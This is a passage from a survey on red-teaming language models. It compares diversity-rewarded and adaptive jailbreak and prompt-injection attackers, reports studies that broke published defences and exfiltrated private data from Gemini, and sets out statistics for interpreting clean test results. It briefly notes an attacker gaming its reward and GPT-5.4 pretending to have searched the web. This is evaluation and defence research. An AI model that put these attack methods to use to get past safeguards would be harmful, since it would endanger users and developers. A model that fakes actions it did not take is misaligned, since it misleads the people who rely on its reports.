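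The evidence is also limited in other ways. All three runs used the same 26 requests from the development set. Tava had reserved another 208 requests from the same benchmark and 172 from HarmBench for the final test, but never scored them. The decision to stop at 12 rounds was partly due to the budget and came after checkpoints at which all three runs had fallen below the threshold. Stopping at such a point tends to make the result look more definite than it is. Every run also used the same success-only reward against a defender that kept changing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the changing defender. A run with a frozen defender and another with a reward for variety would have helped separate the two.

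ADR counts attacks whether or not they work, and the untrained attackers almost always failed, so most of the variety lost in training was variety among failed attacks. Before training, the three attackers' samples contained 20 successful attacks in total, which an automatic labeller assigned to three techniques. The last three batches of training attacks from each run contained 5,616 successes, covering at least six techniques, two of them rare. A tester who collected every successful attack would have had more kinds of attack after training than before, partly because there were so many more successes.

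The measure also fails to distinguish the first and third runs, which both finished with an ADR of 0.63. In the first, 79% of successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical case, while in the third, four techniques each accounted for between 17% and 32%. These shares are approximate because Tava's labels came from the same embedding model as ADR, with no human check. Still, a difference this large would matter to anyone who used the attacks to look for separate weaknesses.

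### Whether rewards for novelty help

Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker often relied on a small set of tactics, even when its goals were varied and ordinary diversity scores looked good. They therefore had it write several attacks in sequence for the same goal. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and gets the highest reward for an attack that works and differs from them. The measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, so changing the subject should add little to the reward. They report that the attacks were considerably more diverse than those from earlier general methods and that success rates remained high.

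Padmakumar and colleagues had less consistent results. On average, their trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the same model without training, though among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both diversity and success on new goals. In other runs, training became unstable and the attacker ended up performing very poorly. A possible cause is that when a developer simply adds a novelty term to the success term, a new but useless attack still gets some reward, and early in training novelty is much easier to achieve than success.

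An attacker can also raise its diversity score without doing anything new, as RL-Hammer did with its surface edits. It can game rewards for success too. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on a single goal, with one fixed detection program as the judge, it wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited quirks of the detector. They found few signs of this when they trained on many goals, each with its own judging instructions.

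Hu and colleagues change the training data instead of using a novelty reward. They collect successful prompts, repeatedly delete one of the two most similar, and train the attacker on the rest. The table shows the effect on attacks against Llama 3.1 8B in 14 categories of harm. A category counts as covered if more than 10% of the attempts in it succeed. The last column gives the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category.

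| Attacker | Success rate | Categories covered | Distinct topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 9 | 196 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 56.2% | 13 | 182 |
| Trained on the same number with near-duplicates removed | 52.5% | 12 | 346 |

Removing near-duplicates lowered the success rate by less than four points and nearly doubled the number of topics. The attacker never receives a diversity score, so it has less opportunity to exploit one. However, the topic count doesn't measure the variety of techniques, since an attacker could cover 346 topics with the same disguise. The count may also favour this method somewhat, because both the deletion and the counting rely on embeddings.

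Ziakas and colleagues train a separate attacker for each of ten styles. When they attack a new model, a selection rule increasingly uses the most successful attacker while still returning to those it has tried least. On GPT-4o, this worked for 29.8% of requests at the first attempt and 93.3% within ten attempts. A rule that nearly always used the most successful attacker so far did better at first, with 36.6%, but reached only 85.6%. The two rules ranked the same way on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4o mini. These rates are probably too high because they count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but this error affects the comparison between the two rules less.

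Zymet and colleagues show the trade-off most clearly, because one setting in their system controls it. They use a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics, and each attack combines a request with one or more tactics. A small network estimates how likely each combination is to work and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score for each combination from its estimated range and picks the one with the highest score, so it sometimes chooses an untested combination over a proven one. Widening the range makes the system try untested combinations more often. The next table shows the results of 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B.

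| Choice of combinations | Successful attacks | Distinct requests among them | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Exploratory setting | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Success-seeking setting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The success-seeking search found almost three times as many working attacks as the exploratory one, but its attacks covered fewer distinct requests and were more alike. They did use more tactics, with 2,933 different ones compared with 1,414 for the exploratory search. The success-seeking search had learned which requests the target model would answer and kept trying them with different tactics. All of those tactics came from the collection, so the search can use a tactic from outside it only when the attacker model departs from its instructions.

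## Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Developers can save the attacks that such searches find as a fixed set and run it against every new model. This takes few resources and gives every model the same test. But once developers train on similar prompts, the attacks are no longer unusual for the model, and a good result is weak evidence of how it handles other prompts.

Suppose a model fails half the time against each of 100 kinds of attack, and a fixed set contains ten of those kinds. The developer trains the model on the ten until it resists them all, but the training has no effect on the other ninety. The attacks' success rate on the fixed set falls from 50% to zero, while the average over all 100 kinds falls only to 45%. Training that protected the model against all 100 kinds would also have reduced the rate on the fixed set to zero, so the developer can't distinguish the two cases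 using the fixed set alone.

An adaptive attacker would drop the ten kinds that had stopped working and try others. In the notation used earlier for distribution shift, a fixed set measures E_Q[L(x)], the average failure rate under a distribution of prompts Q that somebody chose in advance. An adaptive attacker searches for

max over Q of E_Q[L(x)],

where Q can be any distribution of prompts that the attacker is able to send, and it repeats the search for each new model or defence. The attacker thereby creates the distribution shift that the fixed set lacks. The maximum is at least as high as the result on the fixed set, because the attacker could send those prompts too. But a real search may stop short of the maximum, so an adaptive test can also give too low a figure.

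Adaptive attacks can be much more effective than fixed ones, as tests of 2026 models show. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated jailbreak against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as encodings, ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites.

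### Stored and new attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues compared stored and adaptive attacks on the same defences. Their automated attackers wrote triggers, planted text meant to make Gemini send a user's private data to the attacker. One attacker was a version of TAP. Another, Actor-Critic, had one model propose triggers and a second suggest improvements. The third, Beam Search, added random tokens to a trigger and kept those that made the leak more likely. A trigger scored well only if it worked across many conversations that the attacker had not seen.

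The researchers first optimized triggers against Gemini 2.0 with no defence and replayed them against eight defences. Then they ran the searches again with each defence in place. In 16 of the 24 comparisons (three attackers against eight defences), the adaptive attack did at least as well as the replayed one.

In the other eight, adaptation made the attack less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without making the model much safer, so a trigger built against the undefended model may still work. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack against a defence and report the higher success rate.

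The gap was much larger after Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks produced by the same methods. The researchers replayed 1,799 prompts whose triggers they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The results were different when attackers searched for new triggers against each model. The following rates are for the best trigger each attacker found when trying to steal a passport number.

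| Tool and attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The 18% and the 94.6% are not strictly comparable, since the first is an average over many stored prompts and several tools, and the second is for the best trigger for one tool. The changes between models are more informative. The stored prompts suggested an improvement of 74 percentage points, but TAP's success on the calendar fell by only about five. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

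The training did help against new attacks. Across the six rows, the average rate fell from 89% to 42%. It helped most against Beam Search, whose random tokens make its triggers look alike, and least against readable text aimed at the calendar, a tool that was not in the training examples.

A simple defence also stopped most adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues placed a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With it, TAP's success rate on the calendar was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. However, the warning forbids exactly the action that the test measures, so we can infer little from these results about attacks with other goals. The warning could also stop the model from sharing data with someone the user trusts.

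### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied adaptive attacks to twelve defences that other researchers and companies had proposed. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero, using stored attacks or generic searches that took no account of the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attacker:

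- a gradient search over tokens
- an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning
- an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition

Each automated attacker refined its attacks against the model with the defence in place. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automatic judge.

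| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell data from instructions | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
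| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
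| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The defences had looked much stronger against stored attacks. AgentDojo's own attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. For the three prompt-based defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the types of attack that succeeded with and without the defence. This suggests that the defences had blocked particular texts without fixing the underlying weakness.

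The detectors failed because many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes and never told the model to ignore its user. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many harmless messages. Measures of oddity are limited for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

People did better than the automated search. The team compared them on a subset of scenarios and defences, where the search succeeded 69% of the time and human participants as a group broke every case. The comparison favours people somewhat, because it pools hundreds of participants and counts a case as broken if any of them succeeded. The competition also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON, but without the number of attempts these counts don't show which defence was harder to beat.

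Readers can't use the rates in the table to rank the defences either, because the tasks and models differ from row to row. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test. They also placed no tight limit on computation and, for the detectors, gave the search the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Their results are strong evidence that the original evaluations were too weak, but the study didn't aim to establish how much effort an attacker would need to break each defence, and its results don't show this.

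### A public competition

A competition can measure adaptive attacks by many people on many models at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

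Each scenario began with an ordinary conversation between a user and an agent. The participant filled in one piece of outside content, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. For example, an attack might make an agent mark an urgent email as read and then give the user a summary that left out the email. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

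The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants could switch to another scenario or reuse something that had worked, which probably kept their success rate from falling as it does when testers repeat the same requests. On several models, the success rate rose after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective strategy and applied it elsewhere.

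Dziemian and colleagues then tested transfer, meaning whether an attack found on one model works on another. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 competition models and two others. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model, transferred best. These 44 attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5, although they worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

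Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that succeed against robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler explanation that fits the same numbers is that attacks vary in strength and models in resistance, so only strong attacks beat resistant models, and those attacks also beat most weaker models. Under either explanation, a fixed set of attacks that testers collect from weak models will make a robust model look almost invulnerable.

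The transfer test was itself a fixed attack set, so it can overstate the robustness of a newer model. The stored attacks worked on 45% of tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, which Dziemian and colleagues read as a substantial improvement. But participants had been able to adapt their attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of the stored attacks were in the set because they had succeeded against it, while nobody had adapted an attack to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 had also looked much safer than its predecessor in the same kind of replay. Gemini 3 Pro may be more robust, but measuring by how much would require new attacks.

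### Results by attempts and surface

Developers have begun to apply these lessons in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its cards for Claude models, Anthropic reports prompt injection tests by surface, meaning the setting in which the agent works, such as a code repository or a web browser. It also reports an outside benchmark separately from tests by adaptive attackers. In a card from May 2026, it added a live bug bounty, in which outsiders look for failures on several surfaces. The November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still has a separate section on prompt injection.

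The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts. The next table compares that result with figures for other 2026 models. The coding figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from a summary of the Fable 5 card that Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, published, and the figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

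| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
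| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

On Opus 4.6, added safeguards prevented a little over a quarter of the computer-use breaches at 200 attempts, but the model remained far more vulnerable in computer use than in coding.

Success rates in the competition also differed between surfaces, though by less. Attacks worked 4.8% of the time on agents that call tools, 3.1% on those that operate a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The order varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, worked 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% with tools.

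Comparisons between cards need more care. Opus 4.8 appears to do worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, with 2.09% against 0%. The model may have become more vulnerable, but the attackers may also have become stronger or the scenarios harder. Adaptive tests change between releases because developers improve their attackers. Comparisons are safest when one card tests the old and new models in the same way, as with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

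The 0% success rate in the browser scenarios also can't be compared directly with the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, because a browser is only one of the programs that a computer-using agent might operate. The Decoder describes the near-immunity as applying to Anthropic's own software. On Gray Swan's wider test, some attacks on Opus 5 still worked, and the success rate fell less dramatically, from 5.5% to 2.0%.

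### Whether permissive tests exaggerate the risk

Adaptive tests give attackers advantages that an attacker on the internet often lacks. Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organizers had asked companies to switch off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on the agents' single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. Shi and colleagues likewise tested Gemini without the public product's guardrails or a limit on the number of queries.

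Artificial scenarios may add to the exaggeration. Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which Dziemian and colleagues built from transcripts of real coding agents. They suggest that these transcripts resembled the models' safety-training data more closely than the simulated scenarios did. If so, some failures in the simulated scenarios happened because the tests were unfamiliar to the models, and such failures might be rarer in real use. The scenarios also differed in their tasks and harmful actions, so coding could be safer for other reasons.

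An attacker needs to find a working attack only once and can then reuse it, so the success rate per attempt during the search is almost useless for predicting the damage afterwards. Suppose the search takes 200 attempts, which corresponds to the 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5. If the attacker then tries the attack once on each of 1,000 users and it works half the time, it compromises about 500 of them, and roughly 42% of all 1,200 attempts succeed.

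Several of the results support this reply:

- Shi and colleagues could build a highly successful trigger against Gemini 2.0 for less than $10, and it worked in conversations that the attacker had never seen.
- The search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked. Full knowledge raised the rate to 95%, so secrecy would have protected few users.
- In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

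One participant had submitted all 63, so they are evidence that attackers reuse what works. The jailbreak that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro is better evidence of sharing, because somebody had posted it on social media. But attacks found on weak models mostly fail on robust ones, which limits what sharing can achieve. Somebody has to do the hard search on a robust model first.

Sharing an attack also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because once it is public the developer can add it to a fixed set, train on it or filter it out. The harm then depends on how many people the attack reaches before the developer fixes the problem. An attacker who keeps the method private may get more use out of it, and tests on stored sets will then record no successes for it because no such set contains it.

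The phrase "upper bound" also needs a qualification. The competition gave its attackers generous access, but its averages include clumsy attempts by beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate share of the successes. A skilled attacker with less information could still do better than the average participant. The competition also allowed only one turn, which rules out attacks that build up over several.

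Permissive test conditions overstate the risk by an amount that depends mainly on whether the attacker can rehearse. Anyone can open an account with a popular assistant, plant text in their own email and try as many versions as the provider allows before sending one to a stranger. For such products, a result after 200 attempts is a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could do. A company's internal agent is harder to rehearse against if outsiders can't see its instructions, tools or replies. The single-attempt success rate is then closer to what an outsider could expect, unless they already have a method that works on the underlying model.

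## What a test that finds nothing shows

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios or against Opus 4.6 in 200 coding attempts. A model that rarely fails will often pass a test of that size, so neither result shows that the failure rate is zero. Researchers can calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate from such a result, but the limit holds only for prompts like those in the test.

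### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on each prompt with probability p and that a tester draws n prompts independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. After 10,000 prompts with no failures, the 95% upper limit is 0.03% per prompt. A model at that limit would fail on about 300 of a million similar prompts. For the 129 browser scenarios, the limit is 2.3% if we treat them as independent draws from a larger set.

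Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit, so after 10,000 tests with no failures the true rate could be 0.03%, a thousandth of that, or zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often an unsafe model would pass tests of different sizes. The smallest size in the table is 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The table also includes 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

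| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, since (0.995 / 0.99)⁵²⁰ ≈ 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same clean run is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it hardly helps to choose between them.

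### Counting independent tests

Test prompts are seldom independent. Testers often write a few templates and fill them in many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Then 10,000 prompts are worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. If every template always gave the same result, 10,000 prompts from 100 templates would be worth only 100, with a limit of 3%. The correction is approximate, but correlation of this kind always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

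Several replies to one prompt are not independent tests of different prompts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply that a judge rated as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

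Adaptive attacks need a different count again. An attacker who sends 200 prompts, each based on the last reply, has made one trial in Kaur's sense, and a second trial means starting afresh with another attacker or random seed. How much a failed campaign shows depends on how well it separates weak models from safe ones. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a model with the weakness, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe model. When the campaign fails, the odds that the model has the weakness are multiplied by

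(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose, for illustration, that q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. One failed campaign then cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If q₀ is instead 85%, it cuts them only to two thirds, even though the attack works just as often against weak models. A developer could measure q₁ by running the campaign against a model known to have the weakness, but Kaur finds that almost no developers report it. Establishing q₀ is harder because someone must first decide that a model is acceptably safe.

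### Kinds of failure seen only once

Most red-teaming finds failures, and the tester then wants to know how many kinds it missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey species. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest. They found 6,144 species and must have missed others.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to find bugs. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the species. The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n tests, the estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind is

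f₁ / n.

To see why, suppose that one of the n tests, chosen at random, had come last. It would have shown something new only if its kind of failure appears nowhere else in the results, which is true of f₁ of the n tests. If four kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 0.04%. Kinds that appeared more than once don't affect the estimate. With only four kinds seen once, the estimate is imprecise, because another 10,000 tests could easily have produced two such kinds or seven.

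A developer can also estimate how many kinds are still missing with f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If f₂ is two in this example, about four kinds remain. The formulas in *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) then predict that another 10,000 tests would reveal two or three of them and lower the chance that a test finds a new kind from 0.04% to about 0.015%. These estimates can help the developer decide whether more testing is worthwhile.

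When a test finds no failures, f₁ is zero if the tester counts only failures, and the estimate is a useless 0%. Böhme instead counts every kind of behaviour, harmless or not. If 30 kinds of behaviour appeared once each in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 0.3%, and the chance that it reveals a new kind of failure should be no higher. With software, the kinds can be paths through the program, which a tool can record exactly. Language models' behaviour has no equally natural division, so the estimate has the same weakness as coverage by taxonomy. If a tester splits one kind of failure that appeared five times into five kinds that each appeared once, f₁ rises from four to nine and the estimate from 0.04% to 0.09%, though the model and the tests haven't changed.

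Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate. They became more accurate with more tests, even though the fuzzer adapted as it ran, favouring inputs similar to those that had already produced new behaviour. This is encouraging for automated red-teaming, but the estimates predicted what the same fuzzer would find next, and another attacker may search differently.

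Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, published in July, apply the same ratio to people who try out software before its release. If s defects appear exactly once in n encounters, they propose s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect nobody has seen. The ratio tends to be too high because some defects seen once are simply known defects that happened to appear once. The bound needs no assumption about how many defects exist or how common each one is, but it does need several others:

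- The encounters are independent and come from the same population as future users.
- The data record how many people met each defect. A bug tracker with one entry per defect would make every defect look as if it had appeared once.
- The software stays the same. A developer who fixes a defect, or retrains a model, has to count again.

The number n must also include people who met no defect. Otherwise, the ratio describes the next defect report and not the next user.

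The bound holds on average, but not in every sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the ratio s/n averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the ratio was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer who treated s/n as a guaranteed maximum would therefore have been wrong almost half the time. With 100 encounters, the ratio was at least as high as the true chance in 89% of samples.

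All these methods also depend on the judge. Böhme points out that a statistical guarantee covers only the failures the judge can detect. If a judge detects half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will put a limit on how often that kind occurs.

### Prompts unlike the test

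The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model always fails in some small region of the prompt space, and one test prompt in a million falls there. The chance that 10,000 tests all miss the region is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The clean result is correct about the test distribution, but an attacker who finds a region the test missed can send every prompt there. The Good–Turing estimate does not detect this risk because it relies on kinds seen exactly once, and an untested region contributes none. Kaur states more generally that a clean test on one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another unless an assumption links the two. Distribution shift therefore affects the limit itself, not just its precision, so a larger test of the same kind does not solve the problem.

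Software has such regions too. Some programs read a file only if it begins with a particular code, so a fuzzer that never produces that code tests almost nothing past this check. Böhme compares these regions to remote islands with species found nowhere else, and suggests methods that sample more heavily wherever something rare turns up. These methods still have to reach a region once before they can sample it more heavily.

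Researchers can partly measure how far existing test sets are from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real questions. But the real questions were mostly ordinary, and a set of attacks should differ from them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so outside researchers can't tell how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers send.

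One response is to define the distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of tokens by a fixed rule, so that every model faces the same distribution of prompts. They then estimate how often a model produces an extremely long or repetitive reply. Because such replies are rare, they raise the threshold in stages and at each stage sample more prompts like those that passed the last one. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three stages, the probability of passing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. In ordinary red-teaming, testers also move towards prompts that produce failures, but they don't record how improbable those prompts were at the start, so they can find a failure without learning how likely it is. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities varied substantially with the rule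 for making prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Another response is to test with real traffic. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The method predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product. Even with realistic prompts, then, a test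 can mislead if the tools or settings around the model are different.

Williams and colleagues also checked about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies after its release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. The rule of three would give a lower limit of 0.0004%, but it assumes that one example is enough to detect a new kind. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds.

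Testing on real traffic solves much of the problem for ordinary use. It works less well for very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Real traffic also cannot include an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### Rare failures in the replies

A model can also fail on a prompt that the tester did try, as Llama 2 7B did when Nguyen and colleagues repeated their requests. If a tester sends each of 10,000 prompts once and sees no failures, the limit of 0.03% is an average over prompts and replies. At that limit, the model could fail three times in 10,000 on every prompt, or it could always fail on three prompts in 10,000 and never on the rest. An attacker can repeat any prompt a few thousand times in the first case, but in the second has to find one of the bad prompts, which then works immediately.

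Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such failures by sending 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open-weight models. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when the model gave its most predictable reply, and the share that drew at least one harmful answer among 10,000 random replies.

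| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many replies, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as failures even if every reply were safe. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge erred less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but some of the increase for every model may come from such errors. The models tested are also small, and a well-defended commercial model may have far fewer rare failures.

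In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty found that the variety of the replies matters as well as their number. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. The success rate rose steadily as they sampled more replies to the same prompt, and it also rose when they made the sampling more varied without adding replies. Most random replies repeat the same refusal, so a tester learns little from each extra one. On several open-weight models, a method that selects for variety among the replies found failures about as often as large-scale random sampling, with 8–29% of the computation. They also found that varying both the prompt and the replies exposed a wider range of failures than varying either one.

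Safety tuning can therefore make a harmful answer improbable without removing it. To measure how improbable, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample replies from an altered copy of the model that complies more readily, then correct for the alteration. For k replies y₁ … yₖ to a prompt x, the estimated chance of a harmful reply is

(1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × h(yᵢ),

where p is the original model, q the altered copy, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If a harmful reply is a thousand times as probable in the altered copy, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which would normally take many thousands. It needs white-box access.

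Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not designed to get past a refusal, but the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the chance was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A tester who sent the original a million times would probably have seen no harmful reply, so repeating a prompt is not a substitute for testing different wordings.

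### Forecasting from near misses

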